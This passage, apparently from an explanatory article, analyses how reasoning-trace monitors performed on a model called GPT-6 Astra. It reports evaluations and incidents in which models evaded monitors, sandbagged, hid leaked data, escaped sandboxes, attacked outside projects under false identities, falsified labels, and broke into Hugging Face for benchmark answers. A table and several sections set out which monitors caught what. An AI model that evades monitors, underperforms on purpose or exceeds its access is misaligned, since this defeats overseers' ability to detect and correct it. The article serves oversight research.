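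That supports putting the trace behind a button, but not removing it for the minority who need it, such as app developers trying to find out why a product failed. Google's guide recommends reading the thought summaries when a response isn't what the developer expected. A monitor can also read every trace automatically, regardless of how many users are interested in them.

### Trust and the ability to catch errors

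In the forum thread on o3, one app developer wants summaries because they say showing sources and steps builds users' trust, though they don't expect every user to inspect them closely. Another participant always turns summaries off and says that reading the reasoning would leave no time for anything else. If both are typical, summaries could make a product seem more trustworthy to people who never read them.

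More trust is useful only if people trust right answers more than wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and readers accept 80 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. They judge 65 percent of the answers correctly. If adding a summary raises both acceptance rates by 10 points, they still judge only 65 percent correctly, because the additional right answers they accept are offset by an equal number of additional wrong ones.

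Usage figures and developers' requests don't measure whether seeing a summary or raw trace helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. A controlled study would randomly assign people to see the same answers alone, with a summary, or with the raw trace, and record how often they accepted right and wrong answers. It would also need to include wrong answers with convincing traces. The jury of OpenAI models that judged code analyses could see the full trace and still accepted most of the incorrect analyses, and people without expertise in the subject may find such traces just as convincing.

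### Whether companies graded the traces

Users and app developers can't tell from a model's output whether the company graded its traces in training, so they depend on what the company discloses. The company may not know at the time either, as when OpenAI accidentally graded traces for GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure from grading the trace.

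Even if that is right, training could still have put indirect pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment partly by changing its grading during reinforcement learning. If the new grading penalised unwanted actions or statements more heavily, feedback spillover could have made the reasoning less revealing, even if nobody graded the reasoning itself. This is only a possibility, and testing it would require training a second copy of the model with the old grading.

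Astra's architecture is another disputed cause. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique that may have made Astra's thinking less transparent, and OpenAI disputed the report. In its system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its trace. This control grew during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and rose together with the ability to solve tasks without written reasoning. Because Astra differs from its predecessor in many ways, this correlation can't identify the cause.

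### How GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company compared three monitors: one read only the reasoning trace, one read only the actions and final output, and one read both.

In tests where nobody asked the models to hide anything, the trace-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote no trace at all. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. Wording also contributed to the gap on some tests. When a coding task had a constraint that made it impossible to solve honestly, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often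 described the same workaround as ordinary code restructuring.

The monitor that read only actions and final output did better on Astra than on Sol, and part of this gain is real. In a test that added a patient's opinion to a medical question, Astra's reasoning read as if the model had reached the answer independently, but its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. This is the reverse of the pattern in Young's experiments, where answers usually left out hints that the thinking mentioned. An overseer therefore can't assume that the trace always discloses more than the answer.

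Another, less welcome reason for part of the gain is that Astra hid information badly. In one test, the models had to leak confidential figures while preparing a conference recap. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. This made Astra easier to catch, though it was trying just as hard. Even when the monitor saw both the trace and the actions, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

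OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and measured whether monitors noticed. The monitors never saw the instruction itself.

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor reading only the trace | Monitor reading trace and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server | Caught every attack | Caught every attack |
| Attack it, knowing that a monitor reads the trace | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every attack |
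| Secretly escape a sandbox during a coding task | Missed some escapes, mostly at low reasoning effort | Caught every escape |
| Secretly sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems | Missed some sabotage, mostly with step-by-step instructions | Missed almost none |
| Secretly fail questions on dangerous knowledge | Caught less than 11% | Caught almost none |
| Secretly fail coding tasks | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

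In the last column, the first four tests used monitors that looked for the specific misbehaviour, while the last two used the first layer of OpenAI's general production system. Breaking into a server leaves evidence in the model's actions, but a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. Traces therefore matter a lot for detecting sandbagging, and OpenAI concludes for the same reason that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing it.

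But Astra's trace can't fully explain the production monitor's failure on the knowledge questions. The monitor also caught almost none of Sol's sandbagging, although one built to look for sandbagging in the trace caught nearly all of it. Better monitors might therefore recover some of what the table suggests is lost, at least for models that still write down their intentions.

The second row of the table is also worrying because Astra wrote much less reasoning after OpenAI merely mentioned the monitor. However, OpenAI had ordered the attack. In the sandbagging test, where OpenAI told Astra about a monitor but didn't tell it to evade it, Astra hid nothing. The results show that Astra can evade monitors and that, during an assigned attack, it sometimes does so without being told to. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

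OpenAI found a limit on what Astra could hide when it gave the model difficult mathematics problems to solve secretly during a programming job. It selected problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read everything always noticed. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

This inference goes somewhat further than the test supports. The test shows that Astra couldn't disguise one kind of reasoning as another. The monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming job. A model that planned to sabotage a backup would have an easier task. It could reason openly about how the backup works, since the legitimate task requires the same reasoning, and leave out only its intent to sabotage it, without needing a secret code.

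OpenAI released Astra despite these findings because its alignment tests indicated that the model was more likely than Sol to stay within security and safety limits. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of both reasoning and actions to all outside use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A monitor can still detect something suspicious without alerting a person in time. In the sabotage test, Astra had some success at keeping the production system from giving an alert the highest priority, which pages the security team.

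### When raw traces changed the conclusion

Such alerts are important because, according to a researcher quoted by Axios, agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without the help of AI. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark test. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation afterward.

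Astra's system card describes two outside evaluations in which access to the trace changed what the evaluators could conclude. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for example by contributing malicious code under false identities. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

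In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to provoke such attacks, every trace discussed Astra's limits, which an evaluator who saw only the actions might think it had misunderstood. Astra often asked the user for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its raw trace shows that it recognised the messages as automated. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it was right about that, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. AISI doesn't yet know how much this belief affected Astra's actions.

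Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100 (36 percent). Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 51 percent at the highest. Because of these mentions and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

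Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it couldn't check whether Sol had been equally suspicious and had to use the older GPT-5.5, at 28 percent, for comparison. Unequal access to models' reasoning can leave evaluators unable to interpret even a very large difference in behaviour between two models.

OpenAI's largest comparison has a related problem. The company had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. The difference between the models was about as large when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. But this check can exclude only tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

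A less revealing trace could also lower the number of flags directly. This is less likely to explain the fall in serious cases, which typically involve visible actions such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Minor flags, such as concealed uncertainty, also fell, and the concern is greater there because a monitor may need the reasoning to recognise them.

Axios reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models' thoughts to become even harder to monitor. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on the literature and 25 interviews with experts in companies, government, non-profits and universities. They expect the properties that current oversight relies on to erode unless developers intervene, and recommend that developers track and report changes in them. OpenAI says it won't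 accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations.
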